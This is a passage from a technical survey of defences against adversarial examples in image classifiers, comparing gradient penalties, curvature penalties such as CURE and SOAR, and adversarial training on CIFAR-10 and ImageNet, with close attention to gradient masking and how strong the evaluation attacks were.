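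Because a gradient penalty can mask gradients, Finlay and Oberman attacked each image in four ways and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. Besides PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which jointly minimizes the size of the perturbation and a measure of the classification margin. The Boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original by random steps, keeping only those after which the image is still misclassified. LogBarrier also starts from a misclassified image, but uses gradients. Neither the Boundary attack nor LogBarrier depends on the gradient at the original image, which is where the penalty acts.

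PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, as expected if the gradients were informative. Another attack found a closer one for a significant portion of the images, so PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. The errors in the table include the other attacks' successes. The experiment predates AutoAttack, which might have succeeded on more images.

Finlay and Oberman also estimated robustness from their inequality, using sampled values for the remainder. This estimate should be an upper limit on the error, but the attacks exceeded it for the stronger penalty at 8/255 (58.69% error, against an estimate of 55.30%) and for the weaker penalty at 2/255 (24.92%, against 19.40%). The estimates therefore can't support the paper's claim of robustness "through theoretical certification".

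Randomized smoothing provides a second, more reliable check. A program classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and a theorem gives an ℓ2 distance within which that answer is very unlikely to change. When Finlay and Oberman applied this to a network trained with an ℓ2 gradient penalty, the certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 was 37%, compared with 8% for an undefended network, 43% for a network trained on noisy images, and 57% for one that combined noise with adversarial training. Gradient masking cannot inflate this kind of certificate, so the penalty gives real protection, but the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the network on its own.

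Under ℓ2 attacks, the stronger ℓ2 penalty gave a larger average distance to the nearest adversarial image (0.81) than adversarial training at 8/255 (0.74). But the adversarially trained network had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and a fair test would have trained it against ℓ2 attacks. The penalized network also misclassified 20.31% of clean images.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman did not compare against an adversarially trained network because training one would have taken too long. They used a ResNet-50 and counted an answer as wrong only if the correct class was not among the network's top five. At 2/255, the stronger ℓ2 penalty reduced the error from 90.21% to 52.79%. At 8/255, it reduced the error only from 98.94% to 95.93%.

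### ImageNet with a Swin Transformer

Up to this point, gradient penalties had looked competitive only at small budgets, and nobody had shown them to be competitive on ImageNet at all. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, reopened the question with a more recent network, the Swin Transformer. It processes an image in patches and uses attention, a mechanism that lets each patch draw on information from others. They started from a network that had already learned ImageNet and trained it for 100 epochs on

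0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's normalized inputs. Relative to the loss, the penalty has one and a half times the weight that the first-order derivation gives it. Training uses exact double backpropagation and only unaltered images.

The comparison network had the same architecture and the same starting point, and trained on PGD attacks of three steps at 4/255, following what was then the leading recipe for ImageNet. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

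| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the standard for ImageNet, the gradient-penalized network reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one, with slightly better clean accuracy. Both networks lose about the same amount of accuracy on clean images, so their robustness is easier to compare here than on CIFAR-10. The gap in robust accuracy grows from 0.42 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255.

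The smaller gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained for a smaller budget would probably do better there. In Finlay and Oberman's table, the error rate at 2/255 was 6 points lower for the network trained for that budget than for the one trained for 8/255. These results therefore show only that the penalty nearly matches one network trained for a larger budget, not that it matches the best adversarial training at small budgets.

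For budgets up to 32/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps, because AutoAttack would have taken too long at so many settings. The gap between the two networks grew with the budget but stayed below 10 points. Below 12/255, the penalized network kept at least about 10% accuracy, a hundred times the chance level for 1,000 classes. A gap of under 10 points means less at the largest budgets, where both networks' accuracy is close to zero. For example, a network with 18% accuracy is only 8 points ahead of one with 10%, but it is right nearly twice as often. PGD also slightly overstates the penalized network's robustness, giving 54% accuracy at 4/255 where AutoAttack gives 51.58%.

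A heavier penalty improves robustness only slightly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty, lowering the weight of the ordinary loss to match, and trained each version for a further 30 epochs. The best robust accuracy was 52.48%, still 3.64 points below adversarial training, with a penalty weight of 1.4 and a loss weight of 0.6. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points at that setting.

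Changing the images at which the penalty was applied worked better. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. But the adversarially trained network reached 56.49% after one more epoch of training with the penalty on attacked images, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training alone. This method again requires generating attacks during training, so it saves no computation, and the gain is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

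### Checks for gradient masking

Results this much better than earlier ones call for suspicion, because an attack such as PGD can fail simply because it has almost no gradient to follow. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this happen with an ordinary ResNet-50, which kept 0.25% accuracy under ten-step PGD. The loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.030 on the few images the network still classified correctly, compared with 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack then reduced the accuracy to zero.

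AutoAttack already covers the most likely kinds of masking, since only one of its four components follows the cross-entropy gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made several further checks on the penalized Swin network at 4/255:

- Doubling the number of steps in every component except Square Attack raised the attacks' success rate by 0.02 points.
- The extended version of AutoAttack, which includes another loss function and an untargeted search for the decision boundary, raised it by 0.08 points.
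- Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy. PGD on the penalized network's own gradients left 54%, so those gradients were the better guide.
- PGD steps along the gradient itself, instead of its sign, left 65%, as one would expect under an ℓ∞ budget.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.

If the penalty had hidden the useful gradients, at least one of these changes should have exposed many new adversarial images. No attack was designed around the penalty itself, but the penalty acts only during training and leaves nothing in the finished network for an attacker to work around. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments, and it makes masking an unlikely explanation for the 51.58%.

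### Why the activation function matters

The objective is almost the same as in earlier work, so something else must explain the improvement. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected the activation function. Swin Transformers use GeLU, which closely follows ReLU far from zero but bends gradually where ReLU has a kink. SiLU is smooth in the same way.

To test this, they took a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet and swapped its ReLUs for GeLUs or SiLUs. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it briefly on clean images, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD-3. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 4/255:

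| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raises robust accuracy by 23 points when training with the gradient penalty and by 1 point with adversarial training. With a smooth activation, the penalty comes within 3 points of adversarial training on an architecture much older than Swin, so its good results don't depend on using a transformer.

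The ReLU network classifies only 16.94% of clean images correctly, which means that training broke down. Gradient masking would not explain this, because a network that masked its gradients would still classify clean images well.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the kinks. Training follows the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, but in a ReLU network the penalty can jump when a small change in the weights switches a unit on or off, and the computed derivative omits those jumps. Suppose the input to one unit is spread evenly between −1 and 1 across a batch of images. The ReLU has slope 1 on half of the images and slope 0 on the rest, so its average slope is 0.5. Lowering the unit's bias by 0.1 switches it off on another 5% of the images, and the average slope falls to 0.45. But on each image the slope is constant on either side of the kink, so its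 derivative with respect to the bias is zero, and so is the average of these derivatives. The computed derivative therefore gives no indication that lowering the bias would help. With a GeLU, the same change lowers the average slope by about 0.06, and the derivative predicts this correctly.

Etmann expected averaging over a batch to make the jumps harmless. Averaging does make the penalty itself change smoothly, but the example shows that it doesn't restore the missing part of the derivative. This error may do little harm when the penalty is weak, because the ordinary loss dominates training. But if the penalty is strong enough to compete with adversarial training, training moves the weights in a direction that is wrong for much of the objective.

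Adversarial training avoids this problem because it never differentiates a gradient. Its objective is the ordinary loss at a perturbed image, which changes continuously with the weights even in a ReLU network. Finite differences also avoid it because they compare two values of the loss. This may be why Finlay and Oberman could train ReLU networks with a fairly strong penalty, although those networks were still much less robust at 8/255 than adversarially trained ones.

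The optimizer is another possible reason for earlier failures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the size of the gradient changes drastically early in training. At the penalty strengths they needed, even smooth networks collapsed unless trained with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and a very low initial learning rate.

Poor results from older ReLU networks are therefore weak evidence against gradient penalties in general, because many of them may reflect a failure to minimize the penalty during training. However, the ResNet-50 experiment tested the ReLU network at only one penalty strength, which suited the smooth networks, and a weaker penalty would probably have given it more than 6.82%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not have this optimization problem with ReLUs at their much smaller budget. Later work, such as *Why the Maximum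 Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), examines more broadly how the sharpness of an activation's bend affects robustness. The maximum second derivative is about 0.8 for GeLU and has no finite value at a ReLU's kink.

### A small gap at 8/255

A result in an appendix to the Swin paper counts against the claim that gradient penalties match adversarial training only at small budgets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each method, at a budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the penalized network kept 39.60% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 42.05%. This 2.45-point gap is smaller than the gap on ImageNet at half the budget. The penalized network was also much more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%.

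However, the adversarially trained network looks weak. Mądry and colleagues' early model keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.43% robust accuracy and 79.81% clean accuracy for a single-step method, and *D2R* (2025) reports 51.69% and 85.17% for standard PGD training on CIFAR-10. Both papers used wider networks, which explains some of the difference, but hardly a shortfall of 10 to 15 points in clean accuracy.

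The appendix also labels the adversarial training with ε = 4, although the test is at 8/255. If the network was trained at 4/255, the test attacks were twice as large as those in training. However, its low clean accuracy suggests a labelling error, because training with a smaller budget normally reduces clean accuracy less. In Finlay and Oberman's table, the clean error is 6.17% for training at 2/255 and 16.33% at 8/255.

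At 8/255, Finlay and Oberman's attacks left the penalized network with 41.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 54.0%. In the later experiment, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts left 46.66% and 48.85%. The penalty therefore did about 5 points better and adversarial training about 5 points worse. The architectures and attacks differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the weaker baseline accounts for about half of the narrowing of the gap. The appendix also doesn't name the activation function, which matters given the ResNet-50 results. The later experiment shows that a gradient penalty can give substantial robustness at 8/255, but not that it nearly matches well-tuned adversarial training there.

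### Aligning gradients with image edges

Robust and ordinary networks differ in the direction of their gradients. Viewed as an image, a robust network's gradient looks like a sketch of the object, with large values along its edges, while an ordinary network's looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this with the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between edge strength and gradient size at each pixel. It was about −0.45 for the ordinary Swin network and +0.56 for both the penalized and the adversarially trained ones.

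They then tested whether this pattern helps to cause robustness or only accompanies it. They trained a Swin network with a term that rewards cosine similarity between an edge map of the image and the gradient of one class score. They drew the class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned high probability. The term does not limit the gradient's size. The network had 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where ordinary training gives 0.00%. The 35.02% is over 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

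They take this as evidence that gradients resembling the image are a direct cause of robustness, but two failed versions complicate that interpretation. In one, they tried to align the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of a class score, but the alignment had not improved after 27 epochs. In the other, they aligned the saliency map, which records the largest absolute value of the class gradient at each pixel. This network learned gradients concentrated on the edges, but it was not robust because their sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next. A gradient that resembles the image only in magnitude is therefore not enough for robustness.

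Another possible explanation is that edge alignment acts partly as an indirect penalty on the differences between class gradients, which are all the loss gradient depends on. The edge map contains no negative values and is the same for every class. If training aligned all the class gradients with it perfectly, each would be a multiple of one pattern e, and so would their differences, leaving the attacker only one useful direction. The differences could also be small, because the shared part cancels. For example, gradients of 1.0e and 0.9e differ by only 0.1e. A saliency map, by contrast, doesn't fix the gradients' signs, so the gradients of different classes could still point in opposite directions at every pixel. Real alignment is far from perfect, and the experiments don't separate this effect from any benefit of relying on edges.

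### Penalties from 2025 and later

Some later methods return to penalizing the Jacobian. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes its two-to-infinity norm, which is the largest ℓ2 norm of any class gradient. The method estimates this norm from products of the Jacobian with vectors, without computing the whole matrix, and the penalty still beat the alternatives when it was updated only once every several steps. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Both attacks follow the gradients that the penalty changes, so the robustness gains still need to be confirmed with attacks that don't use gradients.

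Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, report much larger gains from another kind of alignment. Their regularizer turns the loss gradient towards the image itself, and in deeper layers towards the layer's own features. If the gradient points exactly along the image, a perturbation at right angles to the image leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations along the image do little harm because they mainly rescale features that are already there. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only images that all the networks classified correctly. These are some of the resulting accuracies, averaged over five runs:

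| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Alignment in three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |

The two forms of Auto-PGD are the PGD versions in AutoAttack. Alignment leads adversarial training by 50 points under plain PGD but trails it by nearly 9 under the targeted attack. Because robustness depends on the most effective attack, the targeted result shows that adversarial training is more robust.

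The pattern across attacks also suggests gradient masking. Square Attack does more damage to the aligned network than PGD, although it uses no gradients, while PGD does more damage to the adversarially trained network. The paper's table of results doesn't state the attack budgets, which may differ between attacks, so comparing two attacks on a single network could be misleading. But each attack had the same settings for every network, so a difference in budget alone would not readily explain why the order changes between networks.

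The table in *DeepDefense* also lists AutoAttack accuracies of 86% to 88% for all networks, including the undefended one. These can't be robust accuracies at the same budget, because AutoAttack includes the targeted attack, which alone reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

A large lead under PGD can almost disappear under a stronger attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning, without a gradient penalty, that kept about 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with about 5% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the reinforcement-learning network had 16.71% accuracy and the ordinary one 15.42%. The aligned network of Lin and colleagues keeps more of its advantage, with 19.35% accuracy under the targeted attack compared with 0%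 for the undefended network.

It may not keep more partly because the alignment between gradient and image carries over poorly to new images. In the first layer, the average cosine between the two was 0.94 on the training set but only 0.54 on the test set. At a cosine of 0.54, the part of the gradient at right angles to the image is still 84% as long as the whole gradient, so an attacker can use that part almost as effectively as the whole.

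## Penalizing the curvature of the loss

The second derivatives of the loss measure how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves, which a gradient penalty does not take into account. They form the Hessian matrix H, which has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Curvature penalties are meant to make the eigenvalues small, so that the loss stays close to its linear approximation and the remainder in the inequality stays small.

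### What adversarial training does to the curvature

The idea of penalizing curvature came from an observation about adversarial training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, using adversarial images for 10 or 20 epochs. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input at each of 100 random test images, sorted them, and averaged the sorted lists. Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero, so the loss curved sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along the others. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large eigenvalues.

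Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between FGSM and PGD. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After fine-tuning, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear within the allowed perturbation, the gradient at the clean image already gives the attacker a good direction, so recomputing it at each step adds little.

These measurements don't show whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues addressed this question with a theorem linking curvature to robustness and a penalty that lowers curvature without training on attacked images.

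### How curvature limits robustness

Consider a classifier with two classes and an image x that it classifies correctly. Its answer changes when the loss passes a threshold t, which is log 2 for the cross-entropy loss. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the gap that the attacker has to close, g the gradient at x, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed positive), and u the matching eigenvector, with length 1. The theorem assumes that the loss near x is exactly quadratic, so that a perturbation r changes it by g·r + ½ r·Hr. The shortest perturbation r* that closes the gap, measured in the ℓ2 norm, then satisfies

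(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 )

The lower bound takes only a few lines to prove. Write a for the length of r*. Since r* closes the gap, g·r* + ½ r*·Hr* is at least c. The first term is at most ‖g‖a, and the second is at most ½νa², because no direction has a curvature above ν. Therefore

½νa² + ‖g‖a − c ≥ 0

Since a can't be negative, it must be at least the positive root of this quadratic, which is the lower bound. The upper bound comes from an attacker who moves along u.

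With a gap of 1, the lower bound gives these distances:

| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The entries for zero curvature or zero gradient are limiting values of the formula. A gradient penalty helps only a little where the loss curves sharply. At a curvature of 10, removing the gradient raises the guaranteed distance only from 0.36 to 0.45, while reducing the curvature to 2 and leaving the gradient unchanged raises it to 0.62.

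The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between these directions was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 2, the length of the shortest perturbation is between 0.62 and 0.81 for a cosine of 0.43, and between 0.62 and 0.65 for a cosine of 0.90.

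The assumption that the loss is quadratic fails badly for confident classifiers. In the earlier two-class example with linear scores, the nearest wrong answer is always at distance 1. When the correct class leads by 2, the theorem's lower bound is 1.17, slightly above the true distance. When both scores are ten times larger, the gradient and the Hessian at the image almost vanish, and the bound rises to about 1,300. The theorem describes how curvature affects a quadratic function, but it doesn't certify that a network is robust.

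Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound without this assumption. They use the margin m(x), the lead of the correct class's score over another, instead of the loss. Let K be the largest norm of the margin's Hessian anywhere within a distance R of the image. Over that distance, the margin can't fall faster on average than ‖∇m‖∗ + ½RK per unit, so any successful perturbation satisfies

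‖δ‖ ≥ min( R, m(x) / (‖∇m(x)‖∗ + ½RK) )

for every choice of R. With a margin and a gradient norm of 1, the best choice of R gives 0.62 for K = 2 and 0.36 for K = 10, the same values as before. In the example with linear scores, K is zero and the bound is 1 at every multiplier, which is correct. However, the bound needs the greatest curvature in a whole region, which is impractical to compute for a large network.

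### The CURE penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their penalty curvature regularization, or CURE. They begin with the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian. It penalizes large eigenvalues most, and there is no need to compute the matrix to estimate it, because

Σᵢ λᵢ² = E ‖Hz‖²

where z is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. The product Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes along z, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

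Hz ≈ ( ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ) / h

Most random directions would miss the few along which the loss bends sharply. CURE therefore uses one chosen direction per image, the sign of the gradient rescaled to an ℓ2 length of 1. The gradient tends to point towards high curvature, as the cosines show, and its sign gives the direction of an ℓ∞ attack. Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. Training then minimizes

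ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

with the factor 1/h² absorbed into the weight γ. During fine-tuning, the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian fell too, although the penalty acts along only one direction per image.

The finite step h reduces the computation, and it is also essential in ReLU networks. A ReLU network's class scores are linear close to almost every image, so the loss's only curvature there comes from the softmax, and this shrinks as the model becomes confident. An exact Hessian penalty would therefore miss most of the bending, which happens where units switch on or off. Suppose the loss has slope 1 up to a distance of 0.3 from the image and slope 5 beyond it. The second derivative at the image is 0. A step of 0.5 gives a curvature of (5 − 1)/0.5 = 8, but a step of 0.2 gives 0 because it doesn't reach the bend.

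Comparing gradients also makes CURE more sensitive to bends in the loss near the end of the step than Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference gradient penalty, which compares losses. A bend just before the end of the step hardly changes the loss there, but the gradient already reflects the new slope.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and kept it there, with a penalty weight γ of 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for the larger WideResNet-28×10. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255, but h may be on a scale from 0 to 1, and anyone reimplementing the method needs to know which scale applies. If h is on the 0-to-255 scale, the step changes each colour value by only 0.03 of a brightness level, which hardly fits their stated aim of measuring the gradient over a larger neighbourhood. If h is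 on the 0-to-1 scale, the step changes each value by 6.9 levels, most of the 8 that an 8/255 budget allows. The values of γ also suggest the 0-to-1 scale, because on the 0-to-255 scale the gradients would be 255 times smaller and the penalty, which squares them, about 65,000 times smaller.

CURE doesn't penalize the size of the gradient directly, so a steep but linear loss would incur no penalty. But the cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, so a loss that is both low and steep has to curve nearby. If its curvature is at most ν, moving a distance ‖g‖/ν against the gradient g lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2ν), so ‖g‖² ≤ 2ν · ℓ(x). For example, with a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of at most 2, the gradient norm is at most about 0.63. Reducing the curvature over a large enough region therefore also limits the gradient.

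### Results at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

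The abstract describes this robustness as "on par with adversarial training", but the gaps are 7.4 and 4.4 percentage points. The CURE-trained WideResNet is also 4.2 points less accurate on clean images. The body of the paper describes the results as slightly worse than those of adversarial training. It suggests that adversarial training may have effects that a second-order analysis misses, or that γ and h may have been poorly chosen.

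The SVHN test used a ResNet-18, 10-step PGD and a larger budget of 12/255. CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy and 91.1% clean accuracy. The figures for adversarial training, 33% robust and 93% clean, come from another paper, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Even so, 41.4% accuracy at 8/255 is much higher than one might expect from a local method with perturbations this large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked whether gradient masking had inflated the result. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and on most images SPSA's perturbations were about as harmful as PGD's.

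Qin and colleagues later attacked CURE more strongly. Their multi-targeted attack tries to raise the score of each wrong class above that of the correct class, one class at a time, and succeeds if any attempt does. They tested the published approach and also trained their own versions with softplus, a smooth form of ReLU. These are their results at 8/255, listed under a WideResNet-28-8:

| Network | Clean | Weak attack (FGSM-20) | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
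|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| CURE, softplus | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial, softplus | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |

Under the multi-targeted attack, the published CURE network scores 7 points lower than the published adversarially trained one. Between the softplus versions, the gap is 3.4 points (4.3 on a deeper network), down from 8.2 under the weak attack. Adversarial training therefore lost more of its apparent robustness than CURE did as the attacks became stronger. If CURE worked mainly by masking gradients, one would expect the opposite.

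The softplus CURE network is slightly more robust than the published adversarially trained network. Some of the improvement may come from the activation, since CURE differentiates input gradients and so has the same difficulty with ReLU kinks as a gradient penalty. But Qin and colleagues attribute the strength of their versions largely to a better learning-rate schedule, which also helped adversarial training. The fair comparison is between the two softplus networks, where CURE comes close to adversarial training at 8/255 but doesn't match it.

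Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) report in *SOAR* that they could not reproduce CURE's published results with either the open-source code or their own implementation.

### Penalizing the Hessian norm directly

Mustafa and colleagues turned their bound into a penalty on the gradient and the Hessian of each margin. To make training practical, they replaced the greatest curvature in the region with the curvature at the training image. This approximation is accurate only if the margin is roughly quadratic in that region, so the algorithm relies on the assumption that they removed from the theorem.

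The penalty uses the operator norm of the Hessian H, which is the largest ‖Hv‖ for any direction v of length 1 and measures how fast the gradient can change. For each wrong class, the program starts from a random v, takes ten gradient steps to make ‖Hv‖ as large as possible, and then updates the weights to reduce it. It never forms H, because software can compute Hv in about the time of a backward pass. But ten classes give nine margins, one for each wrong class, so ten steps for each require 90 such products per image, which makes the inner loop longer than the attack loop it replaces.

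The experiments covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Mustafa and colleagues used 50-step PGD with ten restarts and two loss functions, and compared their method with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, the same objective without the Hessian term. On MNIST, both penalties and adversarial training worked well up to a perturbation size of 4, and above that the Hessian term improved on the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The Hessian term also helped on Fashion-MNIST, but adversarial training was better up to a size of 4. The inequality predicts an advantage only for larger perturbations, because the remainder grows with the square of the perturbation size.

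### SOAR and the danger of weak tests

The second-order adversarial regularizer (SOAR) of Ma and colleagues combines the gradient and the Hessian in one penalty. They replace the loss with its quadratic approximation and look for the greatest value it can take within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget this problem is NP-hard, so they enlarge the budget to the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it, with radius ε√d for d input values. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the radius is 1.74. They then attach the gradient to the Hessian as an extra row and column, with a 1 in the corner, and call the result **H**. Their estimate of the worst loss is

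ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1) · E‖**H**z‖ − ½

with z again a random normal vector, now with d + 1 entries.

Ma and colleagues present this as an upper bound, but the last step of the proof equates the Frobenius norm with the average length of **H**z. The norm is actually the root of the average squared length, which is larger by up to 25%. For a completely flat loss and a tiny budget, the formula gives a value about 0.1 below the clean loss, which can't be an upper bound on the attacked loss. The enlarged ball makes the formula's value too high, and at 8/255 this matters more than the error in the proof. After SOAR training, PGD attacks raised the loss to 7.0 within the ℓ∞ budget and to 20.15 within the ℓ2 ball.

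Another difficulty is that training can reduce the SOAR penalty, like a gradient penalty, by making the model more confident. In logistic regression with weights w, if the model gives the correct class a probability p, the input gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖ and the Hessian has norm p(1 − p)‖w‖². Both approach zero as p approaches 1. This happened when Ma and colleagues applied SOAR at the clean images. The network's average confidence on test images rose to 99.99%, compared with 70.33% for an adversarially trained network.

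The remedy was to compute the penalty at a less favourable point. The program picks a random point within half the budget, takes one gradient-sign step of ε/2, and evaluates both the loss and the penalty there, so SOAR is partly single-step adversarial training. The average confidence fell only to 97.71%, close to the 98.11% of an ordinary network.

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-10 networks on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255. The first-order version in this table replaces the combined penalty with a gradient penalty:

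| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training | First-order version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.95% | 80.64% | 65.84% |
| PGD-20, 8/255 | 56.06% | 42.86% | 32.28% |
| SimBA, 8/255 | 68.57% | 47.27% | 35.97% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 35.94% | 47.84% | 35.92% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted, 8/255 | 18.25% | 38.99% | 27.56% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted, 6/255 | 33.22% | 49.65% | 36.92% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted, 4/255 | 52.64% | 60.11% | 46.91% |

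Under PGD, SOAR's accuracy is 13 points higher than that of adversarial training, and it is still 54.69% after 1,000 steps. Under the targeted version of Auto-PGD, it is more than 20 points lower. Adding PGD steps didn't reveal this weakness because each step followed the same misleading loss. Targeted Auto-PGD uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, so highly confident predictions can't mask the weakness in the same way.

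SimBA uses only the model's scores, so it should have revealed masked gradients, but SOAR appeared most robust of all under this attack. Square Attack also uses only scores, and it lowered SOAR's accuracy far more. Withstanding one gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence against gradient masking if that attack is weak.

Ma and colleagues consider gradient masking, overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and errors in the quadratic approximation as possible causes. They argue that SOAR is not a failed defence because it keeps much of its accuracy under Square Attack. At 4/255, SOAR retains substantial robustness and beats the first-order version by nearly 6 points, but it is still 7.5 points behind adversarial training. At 8/255, the budget for which Ma and colleagues designed SOAR, this network is less robust with it than with the first-order version.

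### Building low curvature into the layers

Penalties such as CURE and SOAR measure curvature at or near the training images. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) instead limit curvature through the network's layers, so the limit applies to every input. They measure normalized curvature, which is the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. Multiplying a function by ten makes both norms ten times larger, so this ratio stays the same, while the Hessian norm alone would suggest that curvature had increased.

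In logistic regression this ratio is p‖w‖, so it no longer vanishes as confidence rises. That may help explain their observation that, on real networks, the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while the normalized curvature was almost the same on both.

The normalized curvature of a whole network is at most a sum of contributions from its layers. Each contribution depends on how sharply that layer bends and on how much the layers before it can stretch a change in the input. Linear layers don't bend, so two things remain to control:

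- The activations. Srinivas and colleagues use a shifted softplus, (1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx))/2), whose normalized curvature is at most β. It approaches a ReLU for large β and the straight line x/2 as β goes to zero. Training learns a β for each activation layer and penalizes large values.
- The stretching. They rescale the weights of convolutional and fully connected layers so that these layers can't lengthen any change, and they limit and penalize the stretching in batch normalization, which rescales features during training.

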